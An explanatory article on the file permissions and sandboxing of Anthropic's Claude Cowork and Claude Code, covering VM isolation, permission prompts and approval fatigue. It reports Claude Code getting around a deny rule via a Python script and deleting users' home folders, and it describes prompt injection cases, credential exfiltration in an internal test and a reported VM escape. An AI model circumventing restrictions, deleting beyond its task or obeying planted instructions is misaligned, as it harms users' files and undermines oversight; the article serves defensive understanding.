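# Claude Cowork's Write Access to User Files: Permissions and Risks

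## What Cowork is and what write access to a folder allows

Claude Cowork lets Claude do office work with the files on a user's computer. It is made by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The user picks a folder and describes the result they want in ordinary language, and Claude opens, changes and creates files there until the job is done. Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview", its label for a product it releases before considering it finished, to learn how people use it.

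Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which works in a project folder and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), that programmers had quickly begun to use Claude Code for almost everything besides programming. Anthropic meant Cowork to offer the same abilities to people who never open a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Anthropic built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

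### Who could use it, and for what

At first Cowork ran only on Macs, and only for subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month. Access widened quickly, as the announcement and Anthropic's *Release notes* record:

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Research preview for Max subscribers on macOS |
| 16 January | Pro subscribers |
| 23 January | Team and Enterprise plans, for organisations |
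| 10 February | Windows, with the same features as on the Mac |
| 9 April | General availability on macOS and Windows; end of the preview |
| 7 July | Web and mobile, in stages, starting with Max |
| 16 September | Cowork's abilities in any Claude conversation, in stages, for Pro and Max |

The Pro plan cost $20 a month, so the minimum price of using Cowork fell by four fifths within four days of launch. By mid-February, anyone with a paid plan and an ordinary office computer could give Claude access to a folder. Most of these people had never used a programmer's tool.

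Anthropic suggested using Claude for chores such as sorting a downloads folder and giving each file a sensible name, turning receipt screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, or drafting a report from scattered notes. Anthropic's current help page, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, also suggests renaming batches of files to a pattern such as year-month-day, and mentions sorting "hundreds of files" at a time. Sorting and renaming change many existing files at once, though few people would think of these tasks as risky.

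### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot replies with text, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as reading files and running commands. The model still produces only text, but the software around it gives it a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use one, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or changes its plan based on the result, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

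On the day Cowork launched, the programmer Simon Willison gave it his folder of blog drafts and asked which recent ones he had not yet published and which of those were closest to ready (*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, 2026). Claude ran a command that listed the files from the past three months and found 46. It then ran 44 separate searches of his website to see which had already appeared, and suggested three drafts. Willison was pleased with the answer, though he had already published one of the three elsewhere and had never intended it for the blog.

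The slip did no harm because the task only involved reading. Had he asked Claude to clear out the drafts he no longer needed, a similar misjudgement could have deleted a file he wanted to keep. He had also typed one request and received one answer, without choosing each of the dozens of actions in between. That is the product's appeal. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, a news report from the launch, contrasted Cowork with tools that wait for step-by-step prompts.

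Anthropic's safety guide, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, divides Claude's tools into read tools, which let Claude see content, and write tools, which let it act, for instance by deleting a file or running a command. Anthropic considers write tools riskier and recommends human oversight where the stakes are high.

### Six operations under one permission

Write access to a folder covers at least six operations: creating, renaming, moving, editing, overwriting and deleting files. Some of these are much easier for an ordinary user to reverse than others.

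Creating a file destroys nothing. If the new spreadsheet is wrong, the user throws it away.

Renaming or moving a file doesn't change its contents, so the user can reverse it if someone knows the old name and location. Restoring one file is easy, but restoring four hundred from new subfolders takes an afternoon unless Claude kept a list of the changes. On a Mac, a file's earlier saved versions usually survive too, because they stay with the file when it is renamed or moved within the same disk volume, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS versions help you recover from errors* (2022).

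Those saved versions are also the main remedy for a bad edit. Apple's *View and restore past versions of documents on Mac* explains that many Mac apps save a version of a document every hour, and also whenever the user opens, saves or renames it. The user can browse these versions from the File menu and restore one. This works well when users spoil their own documents, but it is less dependable after an agent's edit, because apps create the versions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Document versioning* (2025) describes a new version as something an app should make each time the user saves. An agent that writes directly to the file bypasses the word processor, so the user will at best find a version from the last time they worked on the document themselves. Versions are even less dependable for files in iCloud, Apple's online storage. In 2022 The Eclectic Light Company judged that the way macOS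 then handled these files severely limited the value of versions there.

Anthropic designed Claude Code to take a snapshot before each of the user's requests, so that a programmer can rewind the files to an earlier point. The rewind covers edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes by running commands. Cowork can also change files in both ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the desktop app handles file reads and writes, while commands run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. For Cowork, Anthropic instead advises users to keep backups of important files.

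Overwriting, which replaces an existing file with a new one of the same name, is the operation people are most likely to overlook, because it can happen during a harmless one. On Macs and Linux machines, the "mv" command both renames and moves files. The General Commands Manual's *MV(1)*, the reference text for the Mac version, says that this command can replace an existing file without confirmation. Suppose a user wants every receipt named by its date, and two receipts are from the same day. If Claude uses "mv" to give both the same name, the second receipt replaces the first. Nothing appears in the Trash, and the only sign is that the folder holds one file fewer. The command has options to refuse to overwrite or to require confirmation first, so the outcome depends on whether Claude uses them.

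Cowork stops and asks before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic does not say in its safety guide whether replacing one file with another counts as deletion.

### Why a deleted file may never reach the Trash

Most people know they can recover a file after dragging it to the Trash, or to the Recycle Bin on Windows. They may not know that the Trash is just a folder. The file manager moves the file there and erases nothing until the user empties the Trash.

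Files that a program deletes go to the Trash only if the program uses the function for that. Apple's *trashItem(at:resultingItemURL:)* describes this function, which moves an item to the Trash. Apple's *removeItem(at:)* describes a separate function that removes the item outright, along with everything inside it if it is a folder. This second function also removes all old versions of the item, which a user might otherwise have used to undo a bad edit.

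The standard deletion command, "rm", belongs with the second function. According to the General Commands Manual's *RM(1)*, it removes "directory entries", the records that connect a file's name to its data on the disk. The system can then reuse the space, though some of the data may survive for a while. Rubin, MacKenzie and colleagues, who wrote the Linux version of the command, note in its manual that someone with enough expertise or time might recover part of a file's contents.

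Windows is much the same. Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren’t Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?* notes that the Command Prompt, the Windows counterpart of the terminal, does not use the Recycle Bin, and that many other programs may not either.

Even a program that tries to move a file to the Trash can fail, for example because it lacks the right permissions. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer who answered a developer's question in Apple's *Trash support*, said that the typical fallback is to ask the user for confirmation and then delete the file immediately. An agent that works largely through commands goes straight to that fallback if it runs the ordinary deletion command, so the confirmation is the user's last chance to save the file without a backup.

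Many people have no backup, and a backup can restore only the versions of files it copied. Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, can copy files every hour, which The Eclectic Light Company considers too infrequent to capture changes in a document that someone is actively working on. An hourly or even weekly backup would be enough for a folder of old photographs.

### A misread request, or someone else's instruction

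There are two ways in which an agent with this much access can do damage, and the rest of the story turns on them.

First, Claude may misread its user. Suppose someone asks it to "get rid of the old versions" in a folder of contracts, meaning the duplicate drafts. Claude might reasonably delete a signed contract from 2019 as well, because its file name ends in "v1" and there is a "v2" in the same folder. No attacker is involved, and Claude has done what it understood the request to mean. A human assistant could make the same mistake, but would probably work more slowly and might hesitate on seeing the signature.

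The second is that the agent obeys someone else. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. For example, suppose a user saves twenty restaurant reviews in a folder and asks Claude for a ranking. One restaurant owner has added a line to a review telling any AI that reads it to put this restaurant first. If Claude does so, the injection has worked. The harm here is minor because the user only gets a bad recommendation, but an attacker could use the same method to target the user's files.

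A person would see at once that the line is part of a review and not a request from the user, but a language model has no equally reliable way to tell. Its input is a single sequence of text containing the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of every file the agent has opened so far. The software can label each part with its origin, and developers can train the model to give the user's words more weight than a file's. But the labels are part of the same input, and a well-crafted passage may overcome the learned weighting. By contrast, a spreadsheet program can store the word "delete" in a text cell without deleting anything, because its code never treats the contents of that cell as a command.

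Users often want Claude to follow instructions it finds in a file, as when they ask it to fill in a form according to the notes on the second page, so developers cannot simply train it to ignore them all. Claude has to judge whether the user would want each instruction followed, and it can judge wrongly. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise prompt injections and scans incoming content for them, but still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero".

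Anthropic adds in its safety guide that a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can both read content from outside the user's trusted sources and take actions that could harm the user. Write access to a folder allows such actions, and a single file from a stranger is enough to expose Claude to untrusted content. A downloads folder, which Anthropic proposed as a place to start, consists largely of files that other people made.

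The two risks call for somewhat different precautions. Clearer requests make a misreading less likely, but they do little against an injection, since the user may never have seen the planted text. Keeping strangers' files out of the folder helps against injection but doesn't prevent a misreading like the one in the contracts example. Limiting what the agent can do reduces the damage in both cases, as does a prompt that asks the user before the agent acts, if the user reads it. Anthropic already had some experience with such prompts from Claude Code.

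## How Claude Code asked for permission before Cowork existed

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude could read a project's files without asking, but it needed the programmer's consent to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later described this in *How we contain Claude across products* as the simplest defence it could have chosen.

Consent protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to. Anthropic relied on consent because the typical Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), knows what the standard deletion command does, and already installs strangers' software several times a week. Such a user has a fair chance of noticing if Claude proposes something foolish.

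*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal log of the kind of mistake a user would need to notice. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### One prompt and its choices

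Suppose Claude has changed some code and is about to run the project's tests. In an example from Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the terminal shows the description "Run the test suite", then the exact command `npm test`, then the question "Do you want to proceed?" Claude writes the description, so a careful user also reads the command.

"Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and approves the same command for the future. "No" refuses it. The user can add a comment to a plain yes or no. Claude stops after a refusal unless the user added a comment, in which case it takes the comment into account and continues. In 2026 Anthropic added an option to many prompts to switch to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in the user's place.

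How long "don't ask again" lasts depends on the action:

| Action | Does Claude Code ask? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files in the project folder | No | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes, except for some commands that only read | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| Creating or editing a file | Yes, except for Claude Code's own notes and plans | Until the session ends |
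| Fetching a web page | Yes, except from some documentation sites | Permanently, for that site in that project |
| Searching the web | Yes | Permanently, in that project |

Permission to edit files expires when the session ends, while permission to run a command can last for years, even though commands can change files too. The effect of an approved command can also change. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project lists as its test, and Claude may have rewritten that script since the user approved the command.

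Claude Code stores each permanent approval as an allow rule in a settings file, and users can also write their own rules. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule prompts the user every time, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a broad allow rule cannot override them. In a thread from the forum Hacker News that frontpage reproduces, one programmer described letting Claude search files and use Git, which records a project's history, but requiring confirmation before Claude recorded or uploaded changes.

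Rules for commands match the commands' wording, and some commands can do almost anything. An allow rule for the programming language Python covers every Python program Claude might write, including one that deletes files. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic considered many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. Deny rules also match wording, so a differently worded command can get past them. Another Hacker News commenter had seen Claude Code get around a restriction by running a Python script that performed the forbidden action directly.

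Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes in its documentation that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

For a while, Claude Code sometimes asked for consent too late. When a programmer opened an unfamiliar folder, it asked whether to trust the folder, but it had already read the folder's settings, which could make it run commands automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

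### What the approval figures measure

Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, with users giving each prompt less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic usually says that users approve about 93% of permission prompts, based on telemetry (usage data that Claude Code sends back). It does not give the period, the number of users or a breakdown by type of action. In August 2026 it published a newer figure of 97%.

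This approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. Suppose one request in 200 would do harm. A perfect reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.5% of requests, and someone who accepts every request without reading it approves 100%. Both approve more often than the users in Anthropic's data, who presumably also refused requests that were merely unhelpful. Judging how attentive people are requires knowing what share of the harmful requests they refuse.

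Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines Claude sometimes presents before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts. That may mean they read plans more carefully. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and few programmers would object to Claude listing the files in a folder.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

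The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at their own computers may well do better than 13.6%. Low stakes explain the decline less well, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Some of the decline could be due to people who click quickly, since they also get through more prompts. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for replacing manual approval. Even so, the study is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure.

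People also change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% at 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

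Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users checking each step in advance and experienced users letting Claude work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, was more skeptical about the claim for experienced users, stressing that they do not step in much more often than new ones.

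The reasons for interrupting give the sceptics some support. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories mostly describe ordinary steering. A command can also delete a folder in seconds, which may be too fast for the user to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

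Anthropic cautions that findings from Claude Code may not apply to other products. To supervise Claude by interrupting it, a user has to follow its work well enough to notice mistakes, which is hard for someone who has never used a terminal.

### The 2025 sandbox

Anthropic first addressed approval fatigue by having Claude Code ask for permission less often. On 20 October 2025 it introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, which it explained in *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025). The user decides in advance where commands may write and which internet addresses they may contact, and Claude works largely without asking within those limits.

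By default, commands can create, change and delete files only in the project folder and its subfolders. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can read almost everything on the computer, apart from certain excluded folders. Commands have no network access at first. All their traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved addresses. If a command tries a new address, Claude Code asks the user whether to refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently.

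The operating system enforces these limits, using Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. They apply to every program that a command starts, however Claude words the command, so a Python script that gets past a deny rule still cannot delete a file outside the project folder.

Anthropic considers the file limits and the network limits effective only together. An agent with open network access could send out the keys a programmer uses to log in to other computers. If the network were blocked but the agent could write anywhere, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

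An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed that a user's consent offers little protection when an attacker has fooled the user. A researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like ordinary instructions. Its set-up steps included sending the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction had come from the user, so Claude had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped.

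Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. It does not give the number of users or sessions, and its engineers may not work like other people. The figure also doesn't measure whether accidents fell, though people are more likely to read prompts when they see fewer of them.

The sandbox had several gaps:

- Users had to switch it on, and in November 2025 it worked only on macOS and Linux.
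- It took upkeep, because users had to configure each new ability, and some tools did not work inside it.
- The proxy checked where data was going but not what the data was. Approving a large site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, could therefore leave a way out.
- A program outside the sandbox decided, command by command, whether to apply it. A persuasive injection or a tired click could get a command run without it.

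The project folder itself remained exposed to unwanted changes, since Claude had to be able to work there. Programmers usually accept this because Git lets them restore any version they have recorded. People with folders of invoices or holiday photos rarely have a similar way to undo changes.

### Turning the prompts off

Users could also switch off every prompt, with an option that Anthropic named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Programmers call this "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

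Willison explained the attraction of turning off the permission prompts in an October 2025 talk, *Living dangerously with Claude*. With the prompts on, he had to watch Claude constantly and approve something every few steps. With them off, it felt like "a completely different product". He had asked Claude to get a newly released AI model running on hardware where that is notoriously awkward. Claude needed 40 minutes and three more messages from him, and he had breakfast while it worked. He had completed three such projects in 48 hours, none of them a priority.

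Users disagreed about how burdensome the prompts were. One Hacker News commenter complained of having to approve something every 3 to 15 seconds and said every 5 or 15 minutes would be tolerable. Another approved every command and still found working with Claude much faster than working alone.

Willison told the same audience never to use the option, because of prompt injection. He argued that users should assume anyone who can get text in front of the agent controls what it does next. He recommended skipping the prompts only inside a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. Anthropic's advice, which Willison had quoted earlier, was to use the option in a container (a sealed-off environment for running software) without internet access.

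He found this hard to stick to himself. In June 2025, in *Agentic Coding*, he wrote that he had not yet been brave enough to skip the prompts and planned to start inside a container. By late December, in his year-end review, *2025*, he wrote that he skipped them all the time. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and he saw that as the problem, which he called "normalization of deviance", a phrase he borrowed from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In her account, NASA stopped taking a known fault seriously after enough successful launches with it.

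### The clean-up that deleted a home folder

In a Reddit post titled *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, which Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* dates to 8 December 2025, a user described asking Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old project. Claude ran a command to delete three folders called "tests", "patches" and "plan", along with "~/", which stands for the user's home folder.

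On a Mac, the home folder holds the desktop, documents, downloads, saved passwords and most of the user's own files. The command's options made it delete each folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Claude later examined the log and replied that the stray "~/" had caused the loss. Willison (2025) quoted that reply the next day.

The evidence for this story is the user's post and Claude's reading of the log, and some Hacker News readers thought the user had made it up. But the command would do what the post describes. The user also said they had never had trouble with "yolo mode" before, so permission prompts were probably turned off.

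With the prompts on, Claude Code would have shown the command before running it, and a developer who read to the end would have refused it. But the dangerous part was two characters after three harmless names, and most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were more obviously dangerous.

The sandbox, which had been available on Macs for seven weeks, would have been more reliable, but the user had to turn it on. With it on, the operating system would have blocked deletions outside the project folder. The old project might still have been deleted, because it was probably inside the home folder, where the sandbox allows deletion.

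Docker, which sells sandboxing software and so has a commercial interest in such stories, describes two similar cases from that autumn. In October a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on a Linux system, even though he had left the permission prompts on. In November Claude Code tried to remove a folder that it had earlier named "~" by mistake, and the computer interpreted the name as the home folder. A user who read that command carefully could still have thought it was correct.

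Five weeks after the Reddit post, Anthropic launched Cowork for people who mostly could not read such a command. Anthropic decided not to expect them to, and made Cowork run its commands inside a virtual machine automatically.

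## The January 2026 design: a chosen folder inside a virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, a user who wanted help with files opened the Cowork tab of the Claude app, chose "Work in a folder" and picked one. The app started a virtual machine (VM) on the Mac, made the folder available inside it and ran Claude there. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that Claude could not read or edit anything users had not explicitly given it access to, and the VM was there to enforce that limit.

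### Starting a task

Cowork's VM had its own operating system, Linux, although the real computer was a Mac. Starting a task took roughly five steps:

1. The Claude app downloaded a copy of Linux, if the Mac did not have it yet, and started it with the virtualization framework, software that Apple includes in macOS for running VMs.
2. Inside the VM, the app set up a separate user account for the session, with a random name such as "zealous-bold-ramanujan".
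3. It mounted the chosen folder in that account. Mounting a folder makes it appear in a second place without copying it.
4. It also mounted Claude's own settings folder, named `.claude`, along with the user's uploads and a set of "skills", written instructions for jobs such as making a spreadsheet.
5. It started Claude Code inside the VM and passed on the user's request. Claude's commands then ran in the VM as well.

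Outsiders worked most of this out within a day. The first command that Willison saw Claude run used the path `/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts` for his folder. That path did not exist on his Mac, and "mnt" usually stands for "mount", so he guessed that Anthropic was mounting his files in a closed environment. He then had Claude Code search the app's files, where it found Apple's virtualization framework and the Linux download.

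Willison also asked Claude, inside Cowork, to describe the system it was running on, and published the answer under his username as *Linux Container Environment Report* (simonw, 2026). Claude listed a standard edition of Ubuntu Linux with four processor cores, 3.8 GB of memory and about 1,200 software packages. A model can be wrong about its own surroundings, and Claude seems to have drawn a smaller sandbox around the VM when, as one reader noticed, the sandbox was actually inside the VM. But a Hacker News user who examined the app separately found the same framework and nearly the same folders. Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, who led Cowork's engineering, confirmed in that thread that Claude's work ran in "a full virtual machine with only user-selected folders mounted in".

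Anthropic published its own detailed account in May. Willison called its description of the methods fantastic. He often finds sandboxes too poorly documented to know how far he can trust them.

Someone in the Hacker News thread asked Rieseberg whether Cowork copied the folder, since a copy would make it easy to go back to the original. Cowork did not make a copy. Claude worked on the user's actual files, so deleting a file in the VM also deleted it from the Mac. A copy would have let users review the result before accepting it, but the app would have needed disk space for a second set of files and a way to merge in anything the user had changed in the meantime.

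### Passwords and the network

The user's login details stayed in the keychain, the Mac's encrypted store for passwords, and never entered the VM. The VM instead received a token, a temporary digital pass that worked for only one session and had fewer rights than the user's login. Anthropic could cancel the token without affecting that login. This protected passwords in the keychain, but not passwords saved in a document in the chosen folder.

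The VM had no direct network connection, according to the Hacker News user who mapped the system. Programs inside it had to send their traffic through a proxy, which passed it to the Claude app on the Mac. An allowlist determined which addresses they could contact. An Anthropic employee said in the same thread that this was the list the user already had on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and that users could add to it. One user thought the list contained mostly sites that distribute software packages, and said that Claude's request failed when they asked it to open a few of their own websites.

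Cowork's proxy, like Claude Code's, checked only where data was going, and an outside researcher soon found a way to exploit that. According to Anthropic's current safety guide, these network limits also don't apply to web search, connectors or Claude's browser extension. Users could already add connectors and the extension at launch, and each one gave Claude a way to read or act on things outside the VM.

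### Why the whole agent ran inside

Claude Code's sandbox also confines commands to a folder, but it runs them under the user's own operating system. A VM has a separate kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every request to open a file. In Cowork's VM, a Linux kernel handled these requests and was supposed to give commands access only to the mounted folders.

The two designs also treated exceptions differently. Claude Code has what Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls an "intentional escape hatch" for tools that do not work in its sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, normally after asking the user. This option is on by default, but programmers can switch it off.

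The option is useful when a restriction blocks a programmer's work, but it also lets one mistaken approval remove the protection.

The first version of Cowork had no such option. The whole agent ran in the VM, including the loop that sends text to the model and carries out its requests, and no program outside the VM had the authority to run Claude's commands directly on the Mac. If Claude tried to delete something from the Mac's Applications folder, Linux would return an error that the folder did not exist, and the user would see no prompt to approve by mistake. Users could still give Claude more access by connecting another folder, and a folder is easier to understand than a command.

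Anthropic adds that Claude had "no awareness it was sandboxed", though the protection did not depend on that. The phrase can only mean that nothing about the set-up drew Claude's attention to the sandbox, since Claude described it at length when Willison asked.

The VM contained further barriers, including bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code's sandbox uses on Linux. Anthropic counts six main mechanisms in all and says two of them work from outside the VM's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control of the VM.

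That was too optimistic about the files. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at the company Accomplish AI reported in July 2026 that the VM shared the Mac's file system and only hid it from Claude's ordinary account, so an agent with full control could reach whatever the Mac's user could. The layout the Hacker News user posted on launch day already included an entry labelled "Host filesystem access".

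The VM also caused practical problems. It took longer to start than Claude Code alone, and one launch-day user found that the app froze at "Starting Claude's workspace" every time they opened the Cowork tab. Because the whole agent ran inside the VM, Claude could not help when the VM failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the VM for this reason but kept code execution inside. Companies also complained that the security software that monitors their employees' computers could not monitor activity inside the VM. Anthropic let administrators retrieve records of Claude's activity afterwards, but conceded that this was not the same as live monitoring.

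### A boundary for people who cannot read commands

Anthropic sums up its reasoning as "Match isolation strength to the user's capacity for oversight." If users can judge what an agent is about to do, the developer can rely partly on their approval. Otherwise, the developer should set a limit that holds regardless of what users approve. Anthropic's example is a command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. A programmer can read the command and check that it matches only temporary files, which an accountant without programming experience can't do.

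Rieseberg gave a similar explanation in a March 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. To do office work well, Claude often needs to install programming tools that an ordinary laptop lacks. He did not want to ask a lawyer or a marketer whether Claude could install Homebrew, a program that installs other programs, because the consequences are hard for them to assess. He thought that people asked to approve a script would either lack the skill to judge it or not read it. In the VM, Claude can install what it needs without changing the user's own system.

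So Anthropic wanted both to protect the computer and to let Claude work with fewer interruptions. A stronger boundary serves both aims, because it makes it safer to leave Claude alone. But the aims could also conflict, because a user who trusts the boundary may watch less closely what Claude does to the files inside it.

The principle is convincing for commands. Someone who cannot evaluate a command gains little from a prompt that shows it, and the VM protected users whether or not they paid attention. Users still had to decide what to connect, and the strength of the arrangement depended on that decision. It is much easier than judging whether a command is safe, but users had to make it before the work began, when they did not yet know what Claude would do.

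Anthropic encouraged users to give Claude access to some broad folders. Its early tutorial, *Cowork, a research preview*, suggests that newcomers ask Claude to organise their desktop. The tutorial's other examples include the Downloads folder, a folder of contracts and the user's "entire notes vault".

The Latent Space hosts did what the tutorial suggested. One of them, swyx, gave Claude his Desktop during the recording and called it "very scary". His co-host Alessio had already connected his Downloads folder, and Claude had remarked on how many term sheets (outlines of investment deals) it contained and on eight copies of his office lease. When Claude asked swyx how to proceed, one of the choices was apparently to delete "obvious junk", and Rieseberg told him he probably shouldn't click it. The hosts were experienced users and had the head of engineering in the room to advise them, which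 someone alone at home would not have.

If someone keeps almost everything in Documents, connecting that folder gives Claude access to most of the files they could not replace, which may include a family's tax records, a half-finished novel and ten years of letters. The VM still protects macOS and the applications, which they could reinstall. It also keeps Claude away from the keychain and from data stored elsewhere, such as the Mac's mail archive.

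Anthropic built the stronger boundary for office workers, who are less likely than programmers to have a way to undo what happens inside it. Anthropic now advises users to keep backups and to create a dedicated working folder for Claude. The dedicated folder solves much of the problem for users who create one.

### Sorting a folder of 400 files

Suppose a freelance translator connects her Downloads folder and asks Claude to sort it. The folder holds 400 files: 140 documents from clients, 120 photos, 80 invoices and bank statements, and 60 installers for old software. Claude lists the files, opens those with unclear names, such as "scan0041.pdf", decides on subfolders and runs commands to move everything into them.

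If Claude misjudges 3% of the files, 12 end up in the wrong subfolder. She might notice months later, when an invoice is missing from her accounts, but she can still find it.

A mistake in a command can be much worse. If Claude moves the photos one at a time to "Photos" without first creating a folder with that name, the computer renames the first photo "Photos". Each later photo then gets the same name and replaces the one before it, leaving only one of the 120 photos. The VM would not stop this, because every step is an ordinary move within a folder that Claude has permission to change.

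An attacker could also hide a prompt injection in one of the client documents. If Claude followed it, the agent could read her bank statements or change the figures in an invoice. An injection can do damage even if no data leaves the computer. In the Hacker News thread, Willison gave the example of one that makes Claude report a company's sales in Germany as 10% lower than they are.

Whether the agent was mistaken or hijacked, it could reach:

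- all 400 files, including any in subfolders she had forgotten about, which it could read, change, move or overwrite, and delete if no other safeguard intervened;
- Claude's settings folder, which the Hacker News user's map shows as writable;
- internet addresses on the allowlist;
- any email account, website or other service she had opened to Claude through a connector or the browser extension.

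In normal operation, it could not reach:

- her other folders, such as Documents or Pictures;
- passwords in the keychain;
- macOS and her applications;
- internet addresses outside the allowlist, at least from code running in the VM.

A user can easily forget the settings folder because she never chose it, but Claude loads some of the instructions stored there whenever it starts. Anthropic warned in May that an injection saved in such a place could take effect again in every later session, even after she had deleted the document it came from.

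The boundary limits where damage can happen, in this example to 400 files and the settings folder. Within it, she could lose none of the files, 119 or all of them, depending on Claude's judgement, any prompt that interrupts it and her backups.

If the command that deleted a user's home folder in December 2025 had run in Cowork's VM, its "~/" would have meant the home folder of the session's Linux account, so it would have left the rest of the Mac alone. But the app mounted the connected folder inside that home folder, so the command could have deleted everything the user had connected unless another safeguard stopped it.

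### Claude Code in the same folder

The translator could also have opened a terminal and started Claude Code in her Downloads folder. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes the folder where Claude Code starts as a boundary on where it can write. Without the sandbox, though, a command she approved could have written outside that folder.

With the sandbox on, commands could have changed files only in that folder, but they could still have read almost the whole disk. An agent that can read a file can steal it if it also finds a way to send it out. One Hacker News commenter thought this read access made the sandbox "kinda useless" and had replaced it with his own tool. That seems too harsh, since the sandbox would have prevented the loss of the home folder.

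| | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Cowork, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the user gets it | Default | Runs `/sandbox`; macOS and Linux only | Automatic; Mac only |
| Changing the 400 files | After approval | Commands can do so without asking in one of two modes | Allowed; Claude asks before "significant" actions |
| Changing other files | Possible with an approved command | Blocked, unless the user approves an exception | Blocked, unless the user connects another folder |
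| Reading other files | Possible, sometimes after a prompt | Commands can read almost everything | Hidden |
| Internet access for commands | As the user approves | Approved addresses; a prompt for each new one | Addresses on the allowlist |

Automatic protection was probably Cowork's biggest advantage in practice. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026. If a missing component keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it, though Anthropic says it shows a warning first. The original Cowork did no work at all if its VM failed to start, which was annoying but safe.

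For the 400 files, Cowork was hardly safer than Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's comparison lists the area at risk as the "local workspace" in Claude Code and the "mounted workspace" in Cowork. In this example, both are the Downloads folder. Claude Code without a sandbox might have protected the files better if its user read the prompts, because a careful programmer could have noticed that the "Photos" folder did not exist and refused the first move. The translator would probably have approved it, but the VM at least kept the mistake out of her other folders.

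## What Anthropic warned of at launch, and how commentators replied

The VM confined Claude's mistakes to the connected folder but could not prevent them there. Anthropic relied partly on users to do that, and said so in four short paragraphs of the launch announcement, under the heading "Stay in control".

### The announcement

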